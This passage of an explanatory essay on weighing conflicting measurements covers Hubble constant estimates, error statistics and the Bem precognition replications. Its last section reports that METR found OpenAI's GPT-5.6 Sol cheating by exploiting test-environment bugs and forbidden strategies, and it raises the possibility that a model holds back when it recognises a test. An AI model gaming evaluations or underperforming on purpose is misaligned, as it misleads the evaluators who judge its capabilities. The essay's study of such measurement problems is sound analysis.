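P(H) is the prior for the constant, and the average gives more weight to values of p that seemed more likely beforehand. Press usually makes both priors flat. The product covers every way of labelling the measurements good or bad. With 15 measurements, there are 32,768 ways. Press admits he ran the full calculation before Kochanek showed him that it simplifies to a product of 15 bracketed terms.

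The same formula gives the probability that a particular measurement is good. We replace that measurement's bracket with pG alone, sum the result over all values of H, and divide by the same sum with the full bracket. A measurement that conflicts with the others gets a low probability of being good.

Press applied this to 13 published values of the Hubble constant. They came from about ten techniques, including ones based on exploding stars, globular clusters and planetary nebulae. Where rival groups disagreed, he included values from more than one group. With a width of 30 for bad measurements, the constant had a 50 per cent chance of lying between 72 and 77 and a 95 per cent chance of lying between 66 and 82. Most measurements had about a 75 per cent chance of being good. The chance that all 13 were bad was 0.3 per cent.

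A much cruder method gives a similar central value. *Median Statistics* ignores the stated errors and takes the middle value of the same 13, which is 73, with limits of 55 and 81 at 97.8 per cent confidence. Chen and Ratra (2011), in *Median statistics and the Hubble constant*, applied the same method to 553 measurements and found 68 ± 5.5 at 95 per cent confidence. All these ranges include both of today's rival values.

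### Enlarging every error instead

Particle physicists commonly handle disagreement in a simpler way. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements for the field, first takes an average in which precise measurements count for more. It then computes chi-squared, written χ². To get this, we divide each measurement's distance from the average by its stated error, square the result and add up the squares. If the errors are right, χ² should be close to N − 1 for N measurements, a number called the degrees of freedom. If it is larger, the group multiplies the error on the average by a scale factor:

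S = √(χ² / (N − 1))

For the two Hubble values, the weighted average is 68.5 with an error of 0.45. χ² is 25.1 with one degree of freedom, so S is 5.0 and the result is 68.5 ± 2.2. Neither measurement supports this seemingly cautious compromise, because its central value is 4.5 stated errors below one measurement and 2.2 above the other.

The good-or-bad model gives a curve with two peaks. The higher is near 67.4, and the other, near 73.0, is about half as high but twice as wide. At 68.5, the centre of the scaled average, the curve is less than a fifth as high as at the main peak. I use a flat prior for p and a width of 10 for bad measurements, since a modern result that was wrong by 30 would be unlikely to be published. I also include the factors that give each bell curve an area of one, which Press's printed formula omits.

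| Possibility | Before comparing the values | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both measurements good | 33% | 0.002% |
| Only 73.0 ± 1.0 good | 17% | 28% |
| Only 67.4 ± 0.5 good | 17% | 28% |
| Neither good | 33% | 43% |

Because the two measurements disagree, they are almost certainly not both good, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is bad. Press suggests that the data do not support any value if the chance that every measurement is bad exceeds 5 per cent. His 13 measurements passed that test easily, but these two fail it under a flat prior, which is quite pessimistic about astronomers. If we fix p at 0.9 instead, each measurement has a 48 per cent chance of being the good one, and the chance that neither is good falls to 4 per cent, which passes the test.

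The two methods also respond differently to overconfidence. If the distance-ladder team had claimed an error of 0.1 instead of 1.0, with no better evidence, the scaled average would move to 72.8 ± 1.1, almost the team's own result of 73.0. In the good-or-bad model, the peak at 73.0 would narrow, but the probability that this measurement is good would stay at 28 per cent. Press considers this limit on a maverick's influence one of the model's main attractions, for social as well as statistical reasons.

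The scale factor is reasonable if every team has understated its error by about the same proportion. It also spares the compiler from judging whose work is bad. The Particle Data Group intends it for mild disagreements, and may decline to average when χ² is very large. *Bayesian `Hyper-Parameters' Approach to Joint Estimation* (1999) instead let each data set have its own scale. This method also gave two separate values for the Hubble constant, near 50 and near 70, when applied to early measurements of the microwave background.

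### How often stated errors are too small

We can test which picture is closer to the truth by looking at old measurements. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, reviewed past measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. They defined a surprise index, the share of later results that fall more than 2.3 stated errors from the earlier value, which should be about 2 per cent. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put it at roughly 10 to 40 per cent. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission table gives lower figures from the same study, between 0 and 29 per cent for five small sets of values and 7 per cent for a set of 306. The larger set is probably the better guide, and its rate is still more than three times what it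 should be.

Youden's *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) had already pointed to a likely reason. Laboratories often estimated their error from a series of readings taken under carefully controlled conditions, and such readings would not reveal a systematic error.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, made a much larger comparison, of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired the measurements of each quantity and divided the difference between the two by the pair's combined error. If the stated errors were right and followed a bell curve, about one pair in two million would differ by more than 5 sigma.

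| Type of measurement | Pairs differing by more than 2 sigma | More than 5 sigma | More than 10 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with correct errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% | Practically none |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Seven fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |

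The last row includes many studies in which laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer, so they could not steer their results towards it. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 when the true value was about 31. Other mistakes took years to find. At the US standards institute, a ring that held samples in position slipped over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of nuclear half-lives.

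Bailey also found that most researchers judge the typical size of their errors fairly well, but a minority of results, in the tails of the distribution, are wrong by far more than the researchers thought possible. Multiplying every error by the same factor would widen the bell curve without producing tails like these, so the record fits a mixture of sound and unsound measurements better than it fits the scale factor. But the differences follow a smooth curve called a Student-t distribution, which has a central hump like a bell curve but much thicker tails, so many results fall between good and hopeless rather than into two clean groups.

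### What counts as "bad"

That difference in shape affects the answer. Press gives every bad measurement the same width, so a bad result with a stated error of 0.5 can miss by as much as one with a stated error of 1.0. Suppose we instead scale a Student-t curve to each measurement's stated error, with two degrees of freedom, which is close to what Bailey found. The more precise team is then less likely to miss by 5.6. There are still two peaks, but the data favour the region around 67.4 by between three and four to one, whereas the two measurements were equally credible under Press's model. Two measurements can't tell us which assumption is right, because that depends on whether careful teams make smaller blunders or just quote smaller errors.

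Press found that the width chosen for bad measurements usually matters little. This holds for the two Hubble values, each of which has a 25 to 29 per cent chance of being good at any width from 5 to 30. The width matters more when the disagreement is milder. If the two measurements had differed by only 3 sigma, the chance that both were good would be 3 per cent with a width of 5, 15 per cent with a width of 30 and 37 per cent with a width of 100. A very wide curve gives little probability to any particular mistake, so two good measurements that differ by chance become a more likely explanation by comparison.

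Newton's gravitational constant provides a case in which we know how one outlier turned out. D'Agostini (1995), in *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, lists four values in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²:

- the recommended value of 1986, 6.6726 ± 0.0009;
- a German standards institute, 6.7154 ± 0.0006;
- a New Zealand laboratory, 6.6656 ± 0.0006;
- the University of Wuppertal, 6.6685 ± 0.0007.

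The scale factor for these four measurements is 38, and the result is 6.683 ± 0.013, which is more than eleven stated errors from every one of them. Under the good-or-bad model, with a width of 0.03 for bad measurements, the German institute's value has a 1.5 per cent chance of being good. There is also a 46 per cent chance that none of the four is good, because the other three disagree with each other by 3 to 6 sigma. With a width of 0.1, the chances are 12 and 32 per cent. The German value was wrong, and according to Bailey, its authors needed eight years to trace the fault to a plausible but mistaken assumption about one electrical component.

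### Shared faults and correct outliers

The model treats the measurements as independent. Press concedes that someone could "stuff the ballot box" by repeating the same wrong measurement until it prevailed. If a second team also reports 73.0 ± 1.0, then with the same settings as before, the probability that the constant is near 73 and at least one of the two 73.0 measurements is good rises from 28 to 77 per cent. The probability that the 67.4 measurement is good drops from 28 to 7 per cent. These changes would be fair if the second team had used a different method. If both teams relied on the same calibration of the same stars, the probabilities should change much less, as with the equipment that OPERA and ICARUS shared.

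Press wrote that several of his 13 measurements probably had related errors, notably because they used Cepheids, pulsating stars whose brightness astronomers infer from how fast they pulse. He suggested counting closely related measurements as one, and left the problem to a future graduate student.

A correct outlier can be rejected in the same way. If 67.4 is the true value, the second report of 73.0 has made the model nearly dismiss the correct measurement. Similarly, measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a figure 17 kilometres a second below today's. Anyone who had reported the right speed then would have seemed to have faulty apparatus. Bailey finds signs of this pattern across physics, where measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart. This may be because teams use the same methods, or because they look harder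 for mistakes when a result is unexpected and stop looking when it matches the last one.

Press's method reduces the influence of outliers instead of deleting them. If the rest of the data are weak, an outlier keeps its own small peak, so a reader can see that its value is still possible. When Press divided the stated errors of his 13 measurements by three, the single peak split into three. But the formula uses only how well the measurements agree, so it cannot show whether a team that disagrees with all the others is right or mistaken.

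### Shifts instead of blunders

In 2018 Bernal and Peacock proposed a model in which every result may be off by an unknown amount and every stated error may need to be scaled up or down by an unknown factor, but no measurement is completely wrong. The data help determine how large the shifts tend to be. The model adds 2N + 1 unknowns for N measurements, or five for two measurements.

Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, compares the two approaches, first on two imaginary measurements at −1 and +1, each with an error of 0.5. Both approaches give a wider central range and thicker tails than standard methods. Bernal and Peacock's model gives more probability to values moderately outside the pair, such as 3, because both measurements could be off in the same direction, while Press's gives more to values very far away, because both measurements could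 be worthless. In Hatfield's three case studies, the two methods typically doubled the central uncertainty and raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates of these small probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

Hatfield also changes Press's model slightly, so that a bad measurement carries no information and the estimate falls back on what people believed beforehand. This removes the need to choose a width, though a similar choice has to be made in setting the prior. He warns that both methods can still understate the risk if errors are correlated in ways nobody has noticed. He also says later work has shown Press's estimate of the Hubble constant to be accurate, but this is a weak test. Press's 95 per cent range was wide enough to include both sides of the present dispute, though his 50 per cent range, 72 to 77, includes only one.

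### If both measurements are good

All these methods assume that the measurements are of the same quantity. That is true of the two Hubble values only if the standard cosmological model is right, because the lower one, from the microwave background, is calculated by using that model to extrapolate from the early universe to the present. Some cosmologists think both measurements are sound and the model is wrong. In Press's scheme, the microwave-background value would then be bad, even if the detectors and code had worked perfectly.

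To add this possibility to the calculation, suppose there is a 1 in 100 prior chance that the cosmological model is wrong in a way that separates the two values, typically by up to 10. If each measurement has a 90 per cent chance of being good, the 5-sigma gap raises the probability of new physics to only about 5 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the probability rises to about a third. More precise data would make little difference, as with OPERA's neutrinos.

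At the 99 per cent level of trust, a fault would make about 1 pair of measurements in 90 differ by more than 5 sigma, and at the 90 per cent level about 1 pair in 9. Bailey found actual rates of 1 in 42 for particle physics and 1 in 13 for the fundamental constants, and both fall between these predictions. Given those rates and that prior, an undiscovered fault is still more likely than new physics. The case for new physics has to depend on how many separate methods give each value. Gueguen doubts that agreement among several uncertain measurements is enough, and argues that astronomers also need a systematic way to search for errors nobody has thought of.

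## Experiments on precognition and the retesting of a result few believed

In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published nine experiments by Daryl Bem of Cornell University that seemed to show people responding to events that had not happened yet. Few psychologists believed the result, but Bem had used much the same procedures and statistical tests as his colleagues. If those methods had produced a false result here, they could have done so in thousands of other studies. The doubt therefore extended to how the whole field collected and analysed data, whereas astronomers who doubt a value of the Hubble constant can usually suspect one team or one technique.

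### Bem's nine experiments

Bem (2011), in *Feeling the Future*, tested well-known psychological effects with the order of events reversed. In his first experiment, 100 students looked at two curtains on a screen and clicked on the one they thought had a picture behind it. Each student did this 36 times. The computer chose the picture's position only after the click, so there was no position to detect when the student chose. When the picture was erotic, students picked the right curtain 53.1 per cent of the time, or 828 times in 1,560, where guessing would give about 780. With other pictures they were right 49.8 per cent of the time.

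The eighth and ninth experiments tested memory. Students saw 48 words and then typed all they could remember. After this test, the computer chose 24 of the words at random for them to practise. Bem reported that students had remembered slightly more of the words they were about to practise than of the others.

More than 1,000 people took part in the nine experiments. Eight of the nine gave statistically significant results, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. The effects were small, averaging 0.22 standard deviations. Bem put the probability of the nine experiments' combined results occurring by chance at about 1 in 75 billion.

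According to *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* (psi covers telepathy, precognition and the like), the results persuaded very few scientists but led to mistrust of how psychologists run experiments. The model in the first section predicts this when a positive report supports a very improbable hypothesis. The mistrust spread to every study that used the same methods, whereas OPERA's loose fibre reduced trust in only one experiment.

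Critics also had specific reasons for suspicion. *Failing the Future*, by Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French, mentions that Bem's smaller experiments tended to show larger effects. The ninth, with 50 people, had an effect of 0.42, while the seventh, with 200, had an effect of 0.09. Optional stopping, in which a researcher checks the data as they come in and stops once the result is significant, would produce this pattern. An experiment with 50 people needs an effect of about 0.24 to be significant, and one with 200 needs about 0.12, so an experiment that stops early on a significant result always shows a large effect. Bem wrote that he had set a minimum of 100 participants or sessions for each experiment, but the ninth had 50 participants and 25 control sessions.

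Some also suspected that Bem had many comparisons to choose from. In one experiment, students chose between two pictures before the computer repeatedly flashed one of them. Bem noticed that students had tended to avoid neutral pictures they would later see ten times, and suggested that boredom was working backwards in time. His seventh experiment tested this idea and was the one that failed. He still reported a significant effect among the 96 students who said they were easily bored, a group he says he had singled out beforehand. Because he had not published a plan before collecting the data, readers could not check which comparisons he had chosen in advance.

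Flexible analysis can make a large difference. If each experiment had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, at least eight of nine would give significant results about once in 3 billion attempts. If flexible analysis raised that chance to 60 per cent, this would happen about 7 per cent of the time.

Statisticians also disputed how strong the evidence was at face value. The 828 hits in the first experiment favour precognition over chance by at most 19 to 1, and only if we assume in advance that precognition would produce exactly the hit rate observed. If we instead assume that every rate between 50 and 100 per cent was equally likely, the ratio is 1.2 to 1. Bem and two colleagues argued for a prior that gives more weight to smaller effects, which raises the ratio to about 3.5 to 1.

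### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

The nine experiments together still look hard to explain by chance. But ruling out chance does not establish precognition, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes showed in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. His example was an older test by the British mathematician Samuel Soal, in which Gloria Stewart guessed which of five cards another person was thinking about. She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 attempts. Chance would give about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was almost 26 standard deviations above what chance would give.

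The data are about 10¹³⁶ times more probable if Stewart could guess at the observed rate than if she had no such ability. If chance and telepathy are the only possibilities, almost any prior would then leave telepathy practically certain. But Jaynes pointed out that he had only a published report of the experiment, and the report could have come about in other ways. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, left out her bad days or invented the data, or Stewart might have used a small mirror. Jaynes called all of these deception, whether or not anyone intended them.

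The table uses Jaynes's prior for telepathy, 1 in 10 billion, and an illustrative prior of 1 in 1,000 for error or deception. It follows Jaynes in assuming that an error or a trick could produce this score as easily as real telepathy could.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of exactly 9,410 hits if so | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nearly 1 | About 10⁻¹³⁹ | Practically zero |
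| Telepathy | 1 in 10 billion | 0.005 | 1 in 10 million |
| Error or deception | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | Nearly 1 |

The report makes telepathy a thousand times more probable than before, but it makes error or deception nearly certain. Error was ten million times more probable than telepathy before the report and remains so, because both predict the data equally well. As with OPERA's neutrinos, more data would not help decide between them. At Stewart's rate of success, error becomes more probable than chance after about 800 guesses, and the other 36,000 provide almost no evidence about whether she was telepathic.

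Soal's work had convinced some serious people. Scott (1988), in *S.G. Soal*, recalls that the head of philosophy at Cambridge published a 15-page discussion of "telepathic precognition" in 1944. Soal had apparently even passed a retest. Diaconis (1978) describes how one of his experiments at first showed nothing. Several years later, Soal and his co-author noticed that the guesser seemed to be naming the card two places further on in the deck, and the pattern held when they collected new data. Such a test would normally answer the charge that they had picked the pattern after seeing the data. But according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, a computer analysis after his death showed that he had systematically faked results. The retest did not guard against this because Soal kept the records for it too.

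### Is it fair to judge a method by its result?

On a Bayesian view, a psychologist who finds no flaw in Bem's procedure can still reasonably conclude from the result that it must have one, though this may seem like reasoning backwards. Methods have faults nobody has found, and strange results are evidence of them. Similarly, someone whose bathroom scale reads 700 kilograms doesn't need to find the broken spring before distrusting it.

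People do seem to reason this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, asked 100 people how likely the British stock market was to crash within six months. The average answer was 32 per cent. After reading that an economist was completely certain of a crash, the participants raised their estimates and lowered their trust in the economist, as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. When two more economists agreed, trust in the first one recovered.

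Madsen and colleagues then revealed that all three economists had studied at the same school. Belief in the crash and trust in the economists both fell, and they fell further if the school had a bad reputation. In a second experiment, with another 100 people, both fell even when participants didn't know whether the school was good. The experiments show that people adjust in the right direction but can't show whether they adjust by the right amount, which depends on how often participants thought an unreliable economist would predict a crash.

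The reasoning goes wrong if it counts the same surprise twice. In the first section's running example, a positive report raised the probability of a hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.16 and lowered trust in the instrument from 0.9 to 0.15. Both updated figures already take the report into account. A reader who goes back to the prior of 0.01 and weighs the report again, now using a reliability of 0.15, discards nearly all of the evidence and gets a probability of only 0.014.

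In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler reported two studies in which scientists judged research to be of higher quality when its results agreed with their beliefs. One of the studies compared parapsychologists with sceptics. The bias was stronger in general judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than in specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Koehler thought that some of the bias might be defensible on Bayesian grounds. That seems right for the general judgements, since they cover faults that a reader can't see. Marking down a fully described randomisation procedure is harder to defend, since the procedure would look the same whatever the result.

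A more serious worry is that a doubter could explain away any evidence. On Jaynes's figures, no number of correct guesses by Mrs Stewart would have convinced him. He accepted this, but only for that kind of experiment. To persuade a doubter, he argued, researchers have to make error less probable than the effect they claim. Other scientists hadn't believed Jaynes himself when he and a student found a way to measure frequencies in noisy signals that was orders of magnitude better than the usual one. The two gave away their programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, and it won acceptance. Similarly, educated Europeans dismissed stones falling from the sky as folklore until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments for French scientists to study.

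Independent laboratories can have the same effect. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an error that looks like telepathy. The chance that four laboratories all make such an error is 1 in a trillion, a hundred times smaller than Jaynes's prior for telepathy. Four positive results would therefore make telepathy the better explanation, as long as the laboratories' faults had no common cause and nobody had left out the failed attempts.

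Believers in psi can also explain away evidence against it. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task* cites studies in which participants' belief in psi predicted how well they did, and discusses whether experimenters' beliefs matter too. If they do, a believer can blame a sceptic's failed replication on the sceptic's disbelief. So a retest is most likely to change minds if both sides agree on its design before they see the results.

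### The failed replications and publication bias

Bem had urged other psychologists to repeat his experiments. Ritchie, Wiseman and French each repeated the ninth, which had shown the largest effect, with 50 people. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in a database of replications, gives their combined result, and chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to Bem 83 per cent of the time. With 150 people in total, they would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.42 and had about a four in five chance of detecting one of 0.2.

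They sent their paper to the journal that had published Bem. The editor declined to send it for review because the journal did not publish replications, whether they succeeded or failed. Its readers could therefore learn that eight of Bem's nine experiments had supported precognition, but not that three replications had then failed. *PLoS ONE* published the paper in 2012.

Later that year Bem's journal did publish a set of failed replications, by Jeff Galak and three colleagues. They had repeated the two memory experiments seven times, with 3,289 people in all, and found no effect. They also averaged every attempt they could find to repeat those experiments, and got an effect of 0.04, not significantly different from zero. FORRT lists eight replications of Bem's work, of which seven failed and one had mixed results.

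Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Editors cause some of it, and researchers cause some by not submitting failed studies. Parapsychologists knew about the problem and had tried to measure it. Bem cites a 1989 review of 309 precognition experiments, in which the reviewers calculated that it would take 46 unreported studies for every published one to cancel the overall result. But this assumes that the unreported studies averaged zero. If researchers held back their worst results, the average would be lower. If the unreported studies averaged a tenth of a standard error below zero, about five for every published study would be enough.

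A later meta-analysis, also titled *Feeling the Future*, combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and calculated that the data favoured an effect by about 5 billion to 1. Like the 26 standard deviations in Mrs Stewart's case, this ratio is evidence that chance does not explain the results. It would be evidence against bias only if the laboratories had no biases in common, but they worked under the same incentives to publish positive results.

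### Registered reports and a jointly agreed retest

A registered report tackles publication bias by having the journal accept a study before anyone has collected the data. Reviewers judge the question, the method and the plan of analysis, and the journal publishes the result whatever it turns out to be. Researchers therefore gain nothing by searching for a significant result, and the editor can't reject a null one. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* used an early version of the format in the 1970s.

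The format seems to make a large difference. In 2021 Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. An unbiased literature could reach 96 per cent only if nearly every hypothesis were true and nearly every study were large enough to confirm it. Some of the gap may be because researchers choose registered reports to test hypotheses they doubt, as in many replications. In another study that year, 353 researchers rated registered reports well above comparable papers for rigour and about the same for novelty. Neither study assigned papers to the format at random, so they don't show exactly how much of the difference the format caused.

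Registered reports do not show whether researchers followed their plan or recorded the data honestly, and Soal's case gives doubters reason to ask. Kekecs and colleagues tried to address this problem in the Transparent Psi Project, a registered report that repeated Bem's first experiment in several laboratories. A panel of 15 people who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it revised the design until they agreed on it. The panel also approved the few changes from Bem's procedure, such as using different erotic pictures, so it was harder for either side to blame those changes later.

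The software ran on a central server and sent every guess straight to a public archive that recorded any changes. Experimenters had to film a practice session to show that they could follow the script. Outside auditors checked the software and the data. The plan fixed five points at which the team could analyse the results, starting at 37,836 erotic trials and ending at 136,080. The team would draw a conclusion only if four different statistical tests agreed.

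Participants guessed correctly 49.89 per cent of the time, compared with 53.07 per cent in Bem's experiment. The smallest sample the plan allowed was 24 times the size of Bem's and would give a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. Even by that measure, Bem's figure is about 12 standard errors above the new one. The study was designed to detect a hit rate of 51 per cent or more, so it could have missed a much smaller effect. But it removed the known sources of bias from one of parapsychology's most robust experiments and no longer found the effect.

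Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, used the same procedures with 26,483 people. To check the apparatus, they also ran the experiment with a random number generator making the guesses. A machine can't have precognition, so a departure from 50 per cent larger than chance would explain would have pointed to a fault in the software or the statistics. In the first study, for example, the machine's hit rates were all within 0.2 percentage points of 50 per cent, well within chance.

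In the first study, the human participants were right on 49.48 per cent of erotic trials, slightly worse than chance. Nobody had predicted this, and the team had ruled out unplanned analyses in advance. They tested the deficit anyway, reasoning that others would do so with the public data, and found that it was just significant. They then planned a second study to test it, with 127,000 trials, and the deficit appeared again, at 49.65 per cent correct. Chance would produce a deviation that large about once in 77 attempts.

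At that point the team had a surprising effect that a preregistered study had confirmed. Before publishing, they ran a third study of 217,800 trials, and the hit rate was 50.07 per cent. The combined hit rate for the second and third studies was 49.92 per cent, one standard error below chance. Walleczek and colleagues published all three studies and concluded that a false positive was the more plausible explanation for the second study's result.

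## An AI capability measurement published with a warning that no figure was robust

The teams testing precognition could answer a doubtful result by running more trials, because both sides agreed on what counted as a hit. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, doubted the scoring itself. It was measuring how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and the result was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR published all three figures and warned that none was robust, but still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

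### How METR computes a time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time, called the time horizon. A horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds in half of its attempts at software tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model's own working time doesn't affect the figure.

METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. The model then attempts the tasks, usually several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

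log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more able model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

When β is about 0.69, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, and the odds equal the horizon divided by the length of the task. A model with a four-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 (80 per cent) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (20 per cent) on a 16-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

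No theory of how models solve problems requires this curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and also tried a differently shaped curve. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### Estimated times and a shortage of hard tasks

Many of the human times are estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four engineers typically attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

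In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. The strongest models pass most of the short tasks, so their horizons depend mainly on the long ones.

The January revision also changed the readings for models that had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

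A suite of tasks can also become too easy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both tasks that a model passes and tasks that it fails, because the failures set the upper limit. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

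Running the same tasks again does little to reduce this noise. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts, each set by one model at one task. If the attempts were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets would have been all passes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so METR needs more tasks rather than more attempts.

When few failures remain, small choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier models by less. In May, METR gave only a lower limit for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

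### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR therefore tested GPT-5.6 Sol when the suite was already near the limit of what it could measure. The model also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the intended limits. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but this time it also reported the results under two other rules.

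| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the suite can measure |

At 40 hours a week, 11.3 hours of work takes a person about a day and a half, and 270 hours takes nearly seven weeks. The upper end of the middle interval would take more than five years.

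The first and last figures differ because METR didn't know how many of these tasks the model could have solved honestly. A pass gained by cheating is like a positive from an instrument stuck on positive, because the model might have passed whether or not it could do the work. Counting every such attempt as a failure assumes the model could have solved none of the tasks honestly, while counting every one as a success assumes it could have solved them all.

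To see how the range arises, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It passes 8 without cheating, fails 2 and cheats on 10. With β at 0.69, the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success.

| Cheating attempts that would have succeeded honestly | Successes out of 20 | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 11 hours |
| 2 | 10 | 16 hours |
| 5 | 13 | 30 hours |
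| 8 | 16 | 64 hours |
| All 10 | 18 | 144 hours |

The first two honest successes add 5 hours to the horizon, while the last two add 80 because few failures are left by then. Discarding the ten doubtful attempts leaves 8 successes out of 10, which also gives 64 hours. Discarding them assumes that the model would have solved the tasks it cheated on as often as it solved the others, so it is not a neutral choice.

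That assumption is too generous if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, but more reasonable if it takes a shortcut whenever it finds one, however easy the task. Discarding the attempts also left no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

The true value could be lower than even the lowest figure, because METR could mark down only the cheating it detected, and any it missed counted as success. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't account for undetected cheating, or for the possibility that the model could have done some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. OPERA's six-sigma figure had the same weakness, because its error budget covered only the errors the team had thought of.

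METR could have followed its standard rule and published 11.3 hours alone. The rule predated the result, so nobody could have accused METR of choosing it to get a particular answer, as Garwin accused Weber of doing with his thresholds. But readers would not have known that another defensible rule gave a figure six times larger. With the range, they can check whether their conclusions hold at both ends.

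METR could have learned more by closing the loopholes and testing the model again than by running more attempts at the same tasks, which would have had the same problem. In January it had already changed or removed some tasks that were easy to pass without doing the work. It also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model.

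### The conclusion METR drew anyway

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not expect the model to make fully automated AI research possible, or to meet the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls Critical for AI self-improvement. A horizon of 11 hours would fit this conclusion comfortably, but seven working weeks would make it much harder to defend. METR therefore needed other evidence, and used the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

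Such a judgement can depend almost entirely on the trend. Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 20 hours for a model released in June 2026, with a standard error of a factor of two. METR's middle figure, 71 hours, has a standard error of roughly a factor of 5.6, if we treat its lopsided interval as symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Weighting the two by their precision gives a combined estimate of 24 hours. If METR's figure had been 200 hours, ten times the trend's prediction, the combined estimate would still have been only 27 hours.

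A prior based on the past trend is sensible when the trend has held for years, and it is probably right for most new models. But it assumes that the new model follows the same trend as earlier ones, which is in question if progress has suddenly sped up. A trend built from earlier time horizons is also not an independent check on a new one.

The other benchmarks are better evidence because they tested GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Cheating usually raises a score, so if the model had cheated on those tests too, its unremarkable results would be even more reassuring. The benchmarks could still miss a leap in ability if they were too easy to separate the best models, or if the model recognised that it was being tested and held back.

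Some evidence suggests that other benchmarks can stand in for METR's. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared METR's horizons with the same models' combined scores on other benchmarks and found a very close fit. He predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos a month before METR reported "at least 16 hours". This match is weak evidence, though, because METR reported only a lower limit and the real figure could have been much higher.

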